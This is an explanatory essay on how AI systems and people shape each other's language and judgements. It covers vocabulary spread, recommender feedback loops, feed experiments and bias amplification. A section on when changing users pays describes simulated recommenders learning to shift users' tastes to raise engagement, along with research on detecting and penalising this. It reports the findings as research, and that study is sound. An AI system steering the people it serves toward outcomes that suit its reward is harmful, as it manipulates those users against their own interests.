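Suppose a person's first sentence had a similarity of 0.3 to the AI's starting average, and their last sentence had 0.8. Their distance from that average fell from 0.7 to 0.2, so they moved 0.5 closer to it.

| AI members | People | Final agreement | Change from people alone | Who moved more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | | |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% | Probably the AI |
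| 8 | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% | People |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% | People |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% | People |

With three AI members, the AI moved 0.82 on average and people moved 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance. With eight or 12, people moved more than the AI did, but neither side adapted fully and agreement fell. With 18, agreement recovered, with people adapting to the AI.

Each row describes a single group. Players influence one another, so a second group with the same number of AI members might have settled on something quite different. The agreement score also counts pairs of AI members. In the group with 18 AI members, 153 of the 276 pairs consist of two AIs and only 15 consist of two people. The AI members' descriptions were much more alike than people's from the start, so they would have raised the score even if no person had adopted them. The movement figures are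 therefore better evidence than the agreement score that people adopted the AI's descriptions.

The drop in agreement with eight AI members also depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated that condition with a smaller version of the model, agreement was 0.725 instead of 0.534. The smaller model's descriptions varied more from round to round, so people had less to converge on and apparently converged with each other instead. Telling the larger model to keep its wording stable lowered agreement by 9.6%, but more than doubled the ratio of its influence on ideas to its influence on words.

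### Words first, then ideas

For each word that lasted to the end, the researchers counted its early uses and calculated:

AI contribution = AI uses per member / (AI uses per member + human uses per person)

The score adjusts for group size, so 50% means that the average AI member and the average person contributed equally. Chen and colleagues describe the 60.7% for the group with eight AI members as the AI's share of the final words, but that is incorrect because of the adjustment. Without the adjustment, the AI members, who were a third of the players, account for roughly 44% of the early uses.

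To measure influence on ideas, the researchers grouped sentences that mentioned similar objects, properties and relations, and applied the same formula to those groups. With eight AI members, the AI scored about 36% for ideas, less than an equal contribution, but with 18 it scored 100%. So fewer AI members were needed for their words to take hold than for their ideas to. This compares separate groups, so it doesn't show that any one group adopted the AI's words before its ideas.

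The AI's ideas were mostly geometric. Another language model scored each final description from 0 to 1 for how much it compared the figure to something real. The average was 0.80 in the group with three AI members and 0.05 in the group with 18. Typical words changed from "rabbit" and "sit" to "triangle" and "asymmetrical". These averages include the AI members' sentences, but the six people in the group with 18 AI members had largely given up analogies too, since their sentences could have averaged no more than about 0.20 even if every AI sentence had scored zero.

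The participants may still have seen a rabbit and written about triangles because it paid better. The researchers could have tested whether the participants' concepts had changed by showing them a new figure afterwards and asking them to describe it for a friend.

People in the group with 18 AI members reported the lowest agreement with the final description, which suggests that many weren't persuaded. Yet they were more willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, whereas people in the groups with fewer AI members were less willing. Chen and colleagues attribute this willingness to pressure to conform, since people were generally more willing to adopt sentences close to their group's average. The payments also gave people a reason to conform. But only six people played in the group with 18 AI members, so their answers may not be typical.

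In the game used in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, a partner has to pick the described tangram from a grid, so a description can fail. This makes the game closer to an outside check on descriptions. Pairs of people mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", and by the last ten rounds they needed about six words and succeeded 93% of the time. Pairs of AIs rarely used analogies alone and needed about 56 words, but they succeeded 99% of the time. Geometric descriptions can work very well, but they are long for people to write and read.

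Pairs of one person and one AI succeeded only about 70% of the time. Telling the AI to use short analogies, as people do, helped a little, but the mixed pairs still did worse than pairs of people. This may be because the person and the AI saw different things in the figures.

### ChatGPT's vocabulary in unscripted speech

Outside experiments, the clearest trace of language models in human language is a set of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". Written text is poor evidence that people have adopted these words, because ChatGPT may have written it. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were processed with a language model. Researchers have therefore looked for the words in unscripted speech.

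The best-known study is by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended it to podcasts released up to April 2026. To identify ChatGPT's words, they asked OpenAI's models to improve texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, then compared each word's odds of appearing before and after:

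odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the share of original texts containing the word and p₁ is the share of edited texts containing it. If a word appears in 1 in 1,000 original texts and 1 in 10 edited texts, the odds ratio is 111. For "delve" in scientific abstracts edited by GPT-3.5, the ratio was about 380.

The researchers then needed unscripted conversations. They kept podcast episodes in which at least two speakers took turns, and trained software to filter out scripted speech. The software distinguished spontaneous from scripted speech with about 90% accuracy. This left 824,634 episodes.

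For each ChatGPT word, they also estimated how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had never existed. From the words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, they chose the 100 whose use had changed most similarly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then weighted these words so that their combined use matched the ChatGPT word's use before the release as closely as possible, and used this weighted mix as the comparison.

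Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the comparison (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The researchers put each of the 100 comparison words through the same procedure, and none departed from its expected path as much as "delve" had. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. This pattern roughly fits the idea that the words spread from the people who used ChatGPT most, although the researchers had no record of who used it.

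Other words became more common along with "delve". Of the 36 words most distinctive of ChatGPT, 28 rose in use, 13 of them clearly. But the words that ChatGPT uses unusually rarely did not become correspondingly rarer. People seem to have gained words without losing many, unlike the players who gave up analogies when most of their partners were AIs.

### Other explanations for the rise

Some speakers may have read AI-written scripts aloud. Yakura and colleagues reduced this problem by removing scripted episodes, but their software made some mistakes, and a host in a spontaneous conversation can still read a prepared question. Scripts are a less convincing explanation for the whole increase, because it appeared across many words and did not depend on the podcasts that used them most.

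The words might also have become more popular without ChatGPT. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable rise. This makes a slow trend an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out some other change around the end of 2022.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), instead compared 20 ChatGPT words with their synonyms, such as "explore", "investigate" and "examine" for "delve". It used about 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Overall, use of the ChatGPT words rose by about 23%, while use of the synonyms rose by about 3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

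Comparing a word with its synonyms controls for subject matter. If guests start talking more about investigations, "delve" and "investigate" should both become more common. But if people say "delve" instead of "investigate", the synonym becomes rarer, and the gap between the two words grows by more than the rise in "delve". Yakura and colleagues excluded close synonyms for this reason, so their study controls less well for subject matter. The two studies have different weaknesses, so it's reassuring that both found an increase.

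The results for individual words are less consistent. Anderson and colleagues found that "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Align" rose by 37%, perhaps because guests were discussing AI alignment. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too small a change in this sample to rule out chance. Their later period, 2023 to 2025, probably included both the rise of "delve" and the beginning of its decline.

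A change in who is speaking can also be mistaken for a change in how people speak. Anderson and colleagues used the same podcasts in both periods, but Lex Fridman's episodes grew much longer. His show supplied about 21% of the words in the first period and 31% in the second, so some of the increase could come from the vocabulary of one host and his guests. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) raises a similar problem for research papers, where vocabulary may have changed partly because different people were writing.

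The same kind of vocabulary has spread in the news. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a language model the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 endings, and journalists used it in 16. For each language, he tracked the 20 words the model overused most. By 2023–2024, these words had become more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their use rose by an average of 15.1% across all 34, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%.

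This shows how widely the words have spread, but not that journalists have adopted them, since AI may have written or edited some of the articles. The mix of news sites also changed from year to year, which may explain why the words became rarer in eight languages, including Japanese and Korean. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, "emphasize" did not become more common, so a word can evidently become common in AI-edited text without spreading to conversation.

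People can also drop a word once they associate it with AI. "Delve" peaked in podcasts around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) notes that such reversals in scientific writing could come from people adapting, different prompts or changes in the models.

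In speech, it seems likely that "delve" declined partly because people were avoiding it. GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, still favoured "delve" by about 40 to 1 when editing abstracts, so ChatGPT was still using the word when people began to drop it. If people had merely encountered the word less, their use of it should also have returned to its usual level instead of falling below it. The newer GPT-5 uses "delve" less than people do, which may have contributed to the later decline. Less notorious words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than expected.

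### Whether a borrowed word brings a concept

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change the words people use. The chatbot described pictures using one word from each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and the researchers randomly assigned which word each person saw. After each description, participants chose the matching picture and then described it aloud. They used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and its synonym 17% of the time.

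The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures without the chatbot. They still used its words 58% of the time and the synonyms 23% of the time. When asked which of the two words they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

Because the researchers assigned the words at random, scripts and language trends can't explain this result. But the test came only minutes after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The effect also isn't specific to AI, since people pick up each other's words in conversation to a similar degree.

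The experiment shows people adopting words, the shallowest of the four depths. A person who starts saying "cup" instead of "mug" probably still groups the same objects together. Participants used the word for new pictures, but they already knew which objects it covered. To show that they had adopted the chatbot's concept, the researchers would need to test borderline objects. For example, if the chatbot had called a soup bowl with a handle a cup, and participants had later grouped similar bowls with the cups, their category would have changed.

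"Delve" is also unlikely to bring a new concept with it, since delving into a subject is much the same as exploring it. Words of praise might be different. Juzek found that the model overused words for "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18 languages. If journalists now use "groundbreaking" for smaller advances than before, they have lowered their cut-off for it, as someone might for rudeness. But they may only be using a more fashionable word for things they already considered impressive.

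Word counts can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could ask people to rate descriptions of the same inventions, some written before 2022 and some rewritten by a chatbot, and see whether heavy chatbot users call more of the inventions groundbreaking. Earlier ratings from the same people would help, since heavy users may have been easier to impress before they started using chatbots.

Anderson and colleagues worry that people could pick up a model's social or political attitudes in the same way they pick up its words. This is possible, but their podcast data don't test it. A speaker can say "delve" instead of "explore" with almost no effort, whereas a new attitude may conflict with the person's other beliefs.

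### Describing people as language models

Some words borrowed from language models come with a theory of how people think. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) proposes that people may come to believe that human thinking works like a large language model (LLM), and calls this biased belief LLMorphism. A person who says "I must have hallucinated that meeting" may only be joking about a bad memory, but they would be adopting a concept if they came to think that human memory fails in the same way as a chatbot.

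Capraro suggests two ways people might come to describe the human mind in terms taken from language models. They may notice that chatbots write like humans and infer that humans think like chatbots. Or terms such as "training data" and "next-token prediction" may become so familiar that people use them to describe their own minds. People have taken similar metaphors from earlier technologies, including hydraulics and the computer.

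This is a theory, and Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. Yakura and colleagues found that "prompt" became more common in podcasts after 2022, but this is weak evidence for the theory because people now have more occasion to talk about prompting chatbots. They can do that without thinking of a question to a friend as a prompt.

In a related experiment, reported in *large language models have divergent effects on self perceptions*, participants rated their own abilities to act and to feel before and after reading responses from language models. Afterwards they rated both abilities higher but considered them less uniquely human. The higher ratings run counter to Capraro's fear that people will attribute too little mind to humans. Seeing the abilities as less uniquely human fits his proposal better, though someone could also reach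 that view by attributing more mind to machines.

Calling the belief biased also assumes that it is wrong. Capraro mainly argues that similar language doesn't prove similar thinking, since people's bodies, emotions and responsibilities shape what they say. That shows the inference is weak, but its conclusion could still be true. He accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, so a person who applies the idea of prediction from language models to some parts of human thought may have learned something. Experiments on memory and reasoning could independently test how far the comparison holds.

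The concept would matter most if it changed how people judge each other. Capraro's example is responsibility. If a colleague invents a figure in a report, people normally ask whether she lied or was careless. Someone who regards the figure as a hallucination, the predictable output of her training, might not ask. Researchers could test this by describing the same mistake in either ordinary words or the language of AI, and comparing how much people blame her. A difference would show that the vocabulary affects judgement in the moment. People would have adopted the concept only if they went on judging new cases that way in their own words.

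### Models that adapt to their users

Language models also pick up the style of the people they talk to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, asked 16 models to replace one speaker in existing conversations from films, radio interviews and language-learning material. They then compared each model's reply with what the original speaker had said at that point. For length, they used this formula:

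similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is the number of words in the reply, and b is the number in the turn before it. A 30-word reply to a 10-word question scores 1 − 20/40, or 0.5.

In 30 of 48 comparisons (16 models on three sets of conversations), the model matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the original speaker had. In 38, it reused significantly more of the other speaker's words. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally adapted less than models without that training. The conversations were written or edited, and no real user was replying to the model, so people and chatbots may influence each other differently in practice.

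Copying a style is easier than settling on a shared name for something. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, people often proposed short names for the tangram figures, but the AI failed to use them. When the AI described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to keep wording that had worked than wording that had failed. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that special training made models better at developing such shorthand, though not as good as people.

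A person and a model can therefore adapt to each other's language in one conversation, but the changes don't last equally long. The model adapts to the text of the conversation without changing its weights. In the synonym experiment, people kept using the chatbot's words after it was gone.

Models can acquire people's words more permanently through training, including words that people first took from a model. Yakura and colleagues point out that human language is no longer an independent source for training new models. Suppose people learn to say "showcase" from one chatbot, and developers then train the next one on their podcasts. Researchers who began with the second chatbot would find it using a word that people already used, and might conclude that it had learned the word from them.

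## Recommender categories and the people sorted by them

Chatbots and human speech can influence each other only as fast as companies train new models. Recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose and select what to show, can go through this feedback loop much faster. They learn from people's choices, and people mostly choose from what the systems have already selected.

### From choices to categories and back

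A recommender's categories often have no names. Suppose that people who play sea shanties on a music service also play film scores more often than chance would produce. The service can start offering film scores to anyone who plays a shanty. The category is only a pattern in who played what, and no listener has ever grouped the two together. Social media platforms similarly select posts largely by predicting which ones will get views, clicks and watch time, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

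Each recommendation also affects the data that the system learns from next. A listener might like folk and jazz equally but happen to choose folk for six of her first ten songs. If the service then fills 60% of her page with folk and she picks from the page at random, about 60% of her plays will be folk, which will seem to confirm that she prefers it. Her taste is still evenly split at this point, but if she grows fonder of folk because she hears more of it, her taste will move toward the service's mistaken estimate.

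The philosopher Ian Hacking describes a similar loop in psychiatry and the social sciences, which he calls the looping effect, in *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books. Investigators classify people, the classification changes those people, and the investigators then have a different kind of person to classify. Around 1970, for example, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. The early patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, and therapists were drawing out more personalities as part of the treatment.

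*Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) divides the loop into two phases. First, people change their behaviour in response to a classification. Second, if they have changed enough, experts have to revise the classification. Quarks, by contrast, behave the same way however physicists classify them.

Hacking argues that people in 1955 did not experience themselves as having several personalities, or deal with their families and employers on that basis, and that by 1985 they could. His argument doesn't depend on whether multiple personality was a real disorder.

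A psychiatric patient hears the diagnosis, but a listener in the shanty group will probably never learn that the group exists, so she can't see herself as a member. She still gets different songs from listeners outside it. Hacking mentions a rival view that treatments, rather than ideas, change people. A recommender applies a treatment to every category it forms, so it could change people even if that view is right.

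### Predictions that make themselves true

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default on a loan may charge him more interest, which makes him more likely to default. They also give the example of recommendations that shape people's preferences.

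Suppose that a video service predicts how often a user will choose cooking videos over travel videos, and displays cooking more prominently the higher the prediction. If the service gave both equal prominence, she would choose cooking 62% of the time. Each point that the prediction rises above 50% makes her choose it 0.2 points more often:

cooking choices (%) = 62 + 0.2 × (prediction − 50)

The service starts with a prediction of 50%, then retrains on her choices after each round.

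| Round | Prediction | What she then chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 62% |
| After one retraining | 62% | 64.4% |
| After two retrainings | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Eventually | 65% | 65% |

At 65%, retraining no longer changes anything. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. A stable model is one that is optimal for the data it itself brings about:

θₛ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₛ)

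Here θ stands for a model's settings, and D(θₛ) is the data that people produce when the service uses the stable model, θₛ. Retraining reliably reaches a stable model if small changes to the model have only small effects on people and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise, it may never reach one.

The stable prediction is accurate, since she does choose cooking 65% of the time. But the service has already influenced her choices, and her record doesn't show the 62%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that the data a stable model induces cannot show that the model is suboptimal. To find the 62%, the service would have to give both kinds of video equal prominence for a while. The difference can be much larger than 3 points. If her choices were three times as sensitive to the prediction, the prediction would settle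 at 80%.

A stable model also doesn't necessarily make the smallest errors. If the service predicted 70% instead, she would choose cooking 66% of the time, so the prediction would be 4 points too high. Yet its average squared error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, would fall from 0.2275 to 0.2260, because her choices would have become more one-sided and so easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once its own influence is counted.

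Ordinary retraining doesn't find the 70% prediction, because each round treats her latest choices as given. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even lead to the model with the highest error on the data it brings about. Neither the stable nor the optimal prediction accounts for whether she enjoys the videos. A service could predict her choices perfectly while showing her videos she later regrets watching.

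### Advertisements as labels

Some people treat a recommender's category as information about themselves. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied this with advertisements. In one experiment, 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

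The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Those who thought the ad reflected their browsing averaged 4.18, compared with 3.39 for the age-and-gender group and 3.56 for the group without an explanation, according to MediaPost's *Self-Perception May Be Stronger Than Relevance When Targeting Ads*. In another experiment, 197 people saw an ad for a watch. Those who thought an advertiser had targeted them individually rated their own sophistication at 5.15, compared with 4.36 for the others.

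The effect also extended beyond the advertised product. *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*, in The Conversation, reports that people who believed they had received a targeted ad for an environmental product saw themselves as greener and were more interested in giving money to an environmental charity.

In the restaurant experiment, the explanations were the only difference between the groups, so the students must have been responding to what they thought the ad implied about them. But people don't accept every label. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. A recommender that is roughly right about someone may therefore strengthen an interest they already have, but it probably can't give them a new identity this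 way. The effect also depends on users realising that the system has inferred something about them. Many ads carry a small blue triangle to signal this, but few people know what it means.

These results don't show whether the students' concept of sophistication changed. A student might now think he has better taste than he had realised, while judging taste as before. Or he might have lowered his cut-off for sophistication, so that liking an upscale burger now counts. Asking him to rate other people's tastes would help to distinguish these explanations, because if he had lowered his cut-off, he should call more of their tastes sophisticated too.

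### Listeners who steer their recommendations

People can also learn a recommender's categories to influence what it shows them. Designers commonly assume that a user's reaction to a song depends only on the song. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the reaction also depends on what the user expects the system to do next.

The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them over two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations. Half the participants expected to receive personal recommendations at the end. The others thought the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system would now pay more attention to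 likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new.

Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped about three more within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, apparently to give the system more information.

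Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that participants who expected recommendations also made 6.9 more clicks on buttons such as pause and rewind, which the instructions never mentioned. This is a good answer for the effect of expecting recommendations, though those participants may also have been more interested in the task.

The effect of the hints is harder to interpret. If people were responding strategically, a hint about how the system learns should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no significant difference. Participants may have brought strategic habits from services such as Spotify, or some may just have followed the hint.

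The researchers also asked participants whether they try to influence recommendations in everyday life. About 47% described clearly doing so, though the exact figure is unreliable because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and its totals varied widely. One participant wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, or used private browsing to keep a passing interest out of their records.

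The Blink-182 participant had learned something about how recommenders group songs and could use that knowledge, but still hated the song. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that this person's taste had moved toward Blink-182. A platform that trains on such ratings makes the same mistake, as would a researcher who measured human-side convergence by counting clicks. A safer method would be to ask people privately what they enjoy, or to see what they play when no system is learning from it.

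### Genres that form around a playlist

Musicians can earn enough to pay their rent by being placed in the right category. The best-documented case is hyperpop, an exaggerated and deliberately artificial style of electronic pop that became one of Spotify's official genres.

Many of Spotify's genres came from Every Noise at Once, a map of the world's music that Glenn McDonald built and maintained. In an episode of the podcast *Close All Tabs* from the public broadcaster KQED, the music journalist Kieran Press-Reynolds explains how McDonald's software grouped artists. It combined what journalists had called them with features of their sound, where they came from and which artists resembled them. By 2022 the map contained 5,796 genres, according to Rolling Stone UK's *What does hyperpop mean in 2022?*

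People were using the word "hyperpop" before Spotify adopted it. According to Far Out's *Did Spotify invent hyperpop?*, McDonald first saw the word in connection with the British label PC Music in 2014, but it didn't qualify as a genre on Spotify until 2018, when enough artists were making similar music. Spotify launched an official hyperpop playlist in August 2019. Vice's *This Is Hyperpop* described the playlist as the main means of promoting and codifying the style.

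Quinn, a musician, was 15 when her picture appeared on the playlist. She told KQED that some artists were making a living from two or three tracks on it, and that everybody wanted to be included. She also said its popularity pressures artists to keep making the same kind of music. She doesn't consider herself a hyperpop artist. Press-Reynolds describes a feedback loop in which the music industry used the playlist to judge what was popular, and newcomers heard that they should make music like it. If so, Spotify would have found more songs that fit its category partly because the category existed.

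Other musicians resisted the label, and Hacking lists resistance as the last of ten forces that make kinds of people. KRCU Public Radio's *Anatomy of a microgenre* (2025) reports that the singer glaive rejected the label, while ericdoa welcomed it as a home for restless people on the internet. Some younger artists preferred the name digicore, which the curator Billie Bugara defined as "not Hyperpop and not Glitchcore". She was running an official digicore playlist for SoundCloud, another streaming service, so digicore had become a platform's category too.

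Listeners may also have adopted categories from Spotify. Webcore was a visual style that recalled the internet of the early 2000s, until Spotify used the name for a playlist of vaguely electronic songs from different decades and genres. Press-Reynolds then noticed people on Twitter talking about webcore songs. If they were applying the word to songs outside the playlist, they had adopted a new way of grouping music, but they may only have been repeating the playlist's title.

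A platform can't establish a genre just by naming it. KRCU Public Radio observes that Spotify's "metropolis" and "vanguard" playlists have not caught on as hyperpop did, perhaps because they covered styles people already recognised. Hyperpop named something new that musicians were already doing.

It is also hard to say how much Spotify changed, because musicians were meeting in online chat groups during the pandemic and influencing each other directly. People helped choose the songs on the playlist, and guests such as PC Music's founder, A.G. Cook, sometimes took it over, so software alone never set its boundaries. Most of the evidence is what musicians and journalists remember. A stronger study would compare artists' recordings from before and after they were added to the playlist with recordings by similar artists who never were.

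### When changing users pays

Spotify may not have intended to change anyone's music. But training can reward a recommender or a personal assistant for changing its users, especially if the reward depends on more than the user's next choice.

Suppose a viewer watches 60% of the nature clips a service offers her and 50% of the gossip clips. Each gossip clip it offers makes her 5 percentage points more likely to watch the next one, up to a maximum of 90%, while her interest in nature stays the same. The service can expect 6 views from ten nature clips and 7.2 from ten gossip clips, although the expected total for gossip is lower for the first four clips and equal at the fifth.

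If developers reward the system only for the next view, it will learn to offer her nature clips, but if they reward it for total views over ten clips, it can get more views by offering gossip. By the end, she watches nine gossip clips out of ten, which makes her more engaged and easier to predict. As in the network experiment with early losses, the system learns the better strategy only if its reward covers enough later steps.

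A recommender that changes who its users are or what they like also changes the data it will later receive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls this auto-induced distributional shift and studies it in a simulated recommender.

The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, but a change in training can expose it. When the researchers added meta-learning, an outer layer of training that adjusts how the system learns, strong versions performed better by shifting the simulated users. Developers could therefore create the problem by upgrading the training method, without changing the stated goal.

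*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to detect such shifts before a company releases a system. The method estimates how a new recommender would change users' preferences, then evaluates its recommendations against two other sets of preferences: the ones users started with and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The random case is a baseline for how tastes would have drifted anyway.

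The researchers then penalised systems for moving users away from these baselines. In simulations, the penalised systems kept users significantly closer to the baselines than the others did, whether they considered only the next choice or planned further ahead. The baselines may not be the preferences that ought to count, since people's tastes can also improve.

Both studies show that training can produce a recommender that changes its users, if their tastes respond in the right way. But the researchers had to decide how their simulated users would respond, and real people may be harder to change or may stop using the recommender. The simulations also don't show that any company's recommender has learned such a strategy. The 2022 paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences, so a method that works on simulated users could misjudge real ones. The method's designers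 can check whether it predicts people's behaviour, but the Blink-182 example shows that behaviour doesn't always reflect people's tastes.

### Experiments on real feeds

Several large experiments that altered people's feeds have found little or no effect on their political attitudes, which is evidence that feeds don't strongly change what people think.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Recommending more partisan videos had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

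During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithm's selection in people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with posts in chronological order. This changed what people saw and reduced how much they used the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why switching an algorithm off might reveal so little. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some users had already been using each kind of feed, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

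Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on shifted political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already had it.

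The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off, so some of its influence had become part of their own choices. A chronological feed doesn't restore the original standard, because it shows posts from the accounts a person follows now. The finding about priorities concerns which issues people think matter, so it is also closer to a change in standards than a new opinion of a politician would be.

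Only 1,206 of the participants had started with the chronological feed, which was not X's default, and people who avoid the algorithm may respond to it differently from others. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings toward their own party and the other one. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks of the experiment.

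That reply is strong against a 23-minute study but weaker against the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. Five alternative algorithms promoted posts such as constructive comments, news from varied sources and political content likely to interest both parties. Together, they reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

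The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. Empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news and well-being did not change. The change in polarisation is small for one person, but the same gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so many participants presumably still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

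If feeds changed attitudes steadily over time, six months should have had a much larger effect than a few days. Yet an earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X, reduced the gap by 2.1 points in ten days. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different algorithms, but it gives no sign that small effects build up. Slow change over many years remains possible. People who predict it should say how large the change should be after one or two years, because otherwise no experiment could count against their prediction.

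These experiments mostly measured political attitudes, which people may hold more firmly than their ideas about which songs belong together. None tested whether users had begun to sort new things the way the recommender did. Researchers could test this by asking people to group unfamiliar songs, without seeing any playlists, before and after a year with different recommenders.

Even that would miss some of what happened in hyperpop, because changing one person's feed doesn't change what people post or record. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, partly because creators would then have a reason to make different things. To measure this for music, a streaming service would have to introduce a genre playlist in some countries and not others, then track what musicians there recorded.

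## Errors and opinions that people pick up from AI

A person who learns from a machine often has no score or survival record that would reveal the machine's mistakes. To study these cases, researchers have built machines with known errors and checked whether the people who work with them start making the same errors.

### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended the faces from sad and happy photographs, so they knew the right answers. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

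The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. It labelled 65% of new sets "sad". The network could do the task well, since it reached 96% accuracy when they trained it on the correct answers. But the participants had been right only 63% of the time, and a network can use a slight bias in such noisy data to improve its predictions.

Suppose the training answers are pure noise, except that 53% of them are "sad". A network that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2% of them. One that always answers "sad" will match 53%. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, and it answered "sad" every time. When they used correct answers and switched enough of them to create a 3% bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%.

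Next, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. For another 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the biased network's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. More importantly, the share of sets they called sad before seeing the network's answer rose from 51% in the first block of 50 sets to 61% in the last.

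People who worked with human partners did not become more biased. But those partners had called only about 55% of sets sad, so there was less bias to learn. The researchers therefore also misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants were told | "Sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 61.4% in the last block |
| Network | Person | 55.3% in the last block |
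| People | AI | 54.6% in the last block |
| People | Person | 51.5% on average, with no clear rise |

Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI made people more biased. Glickman and Sharot note that learning from the AI can be rational for someone who thinks it is better at the task.

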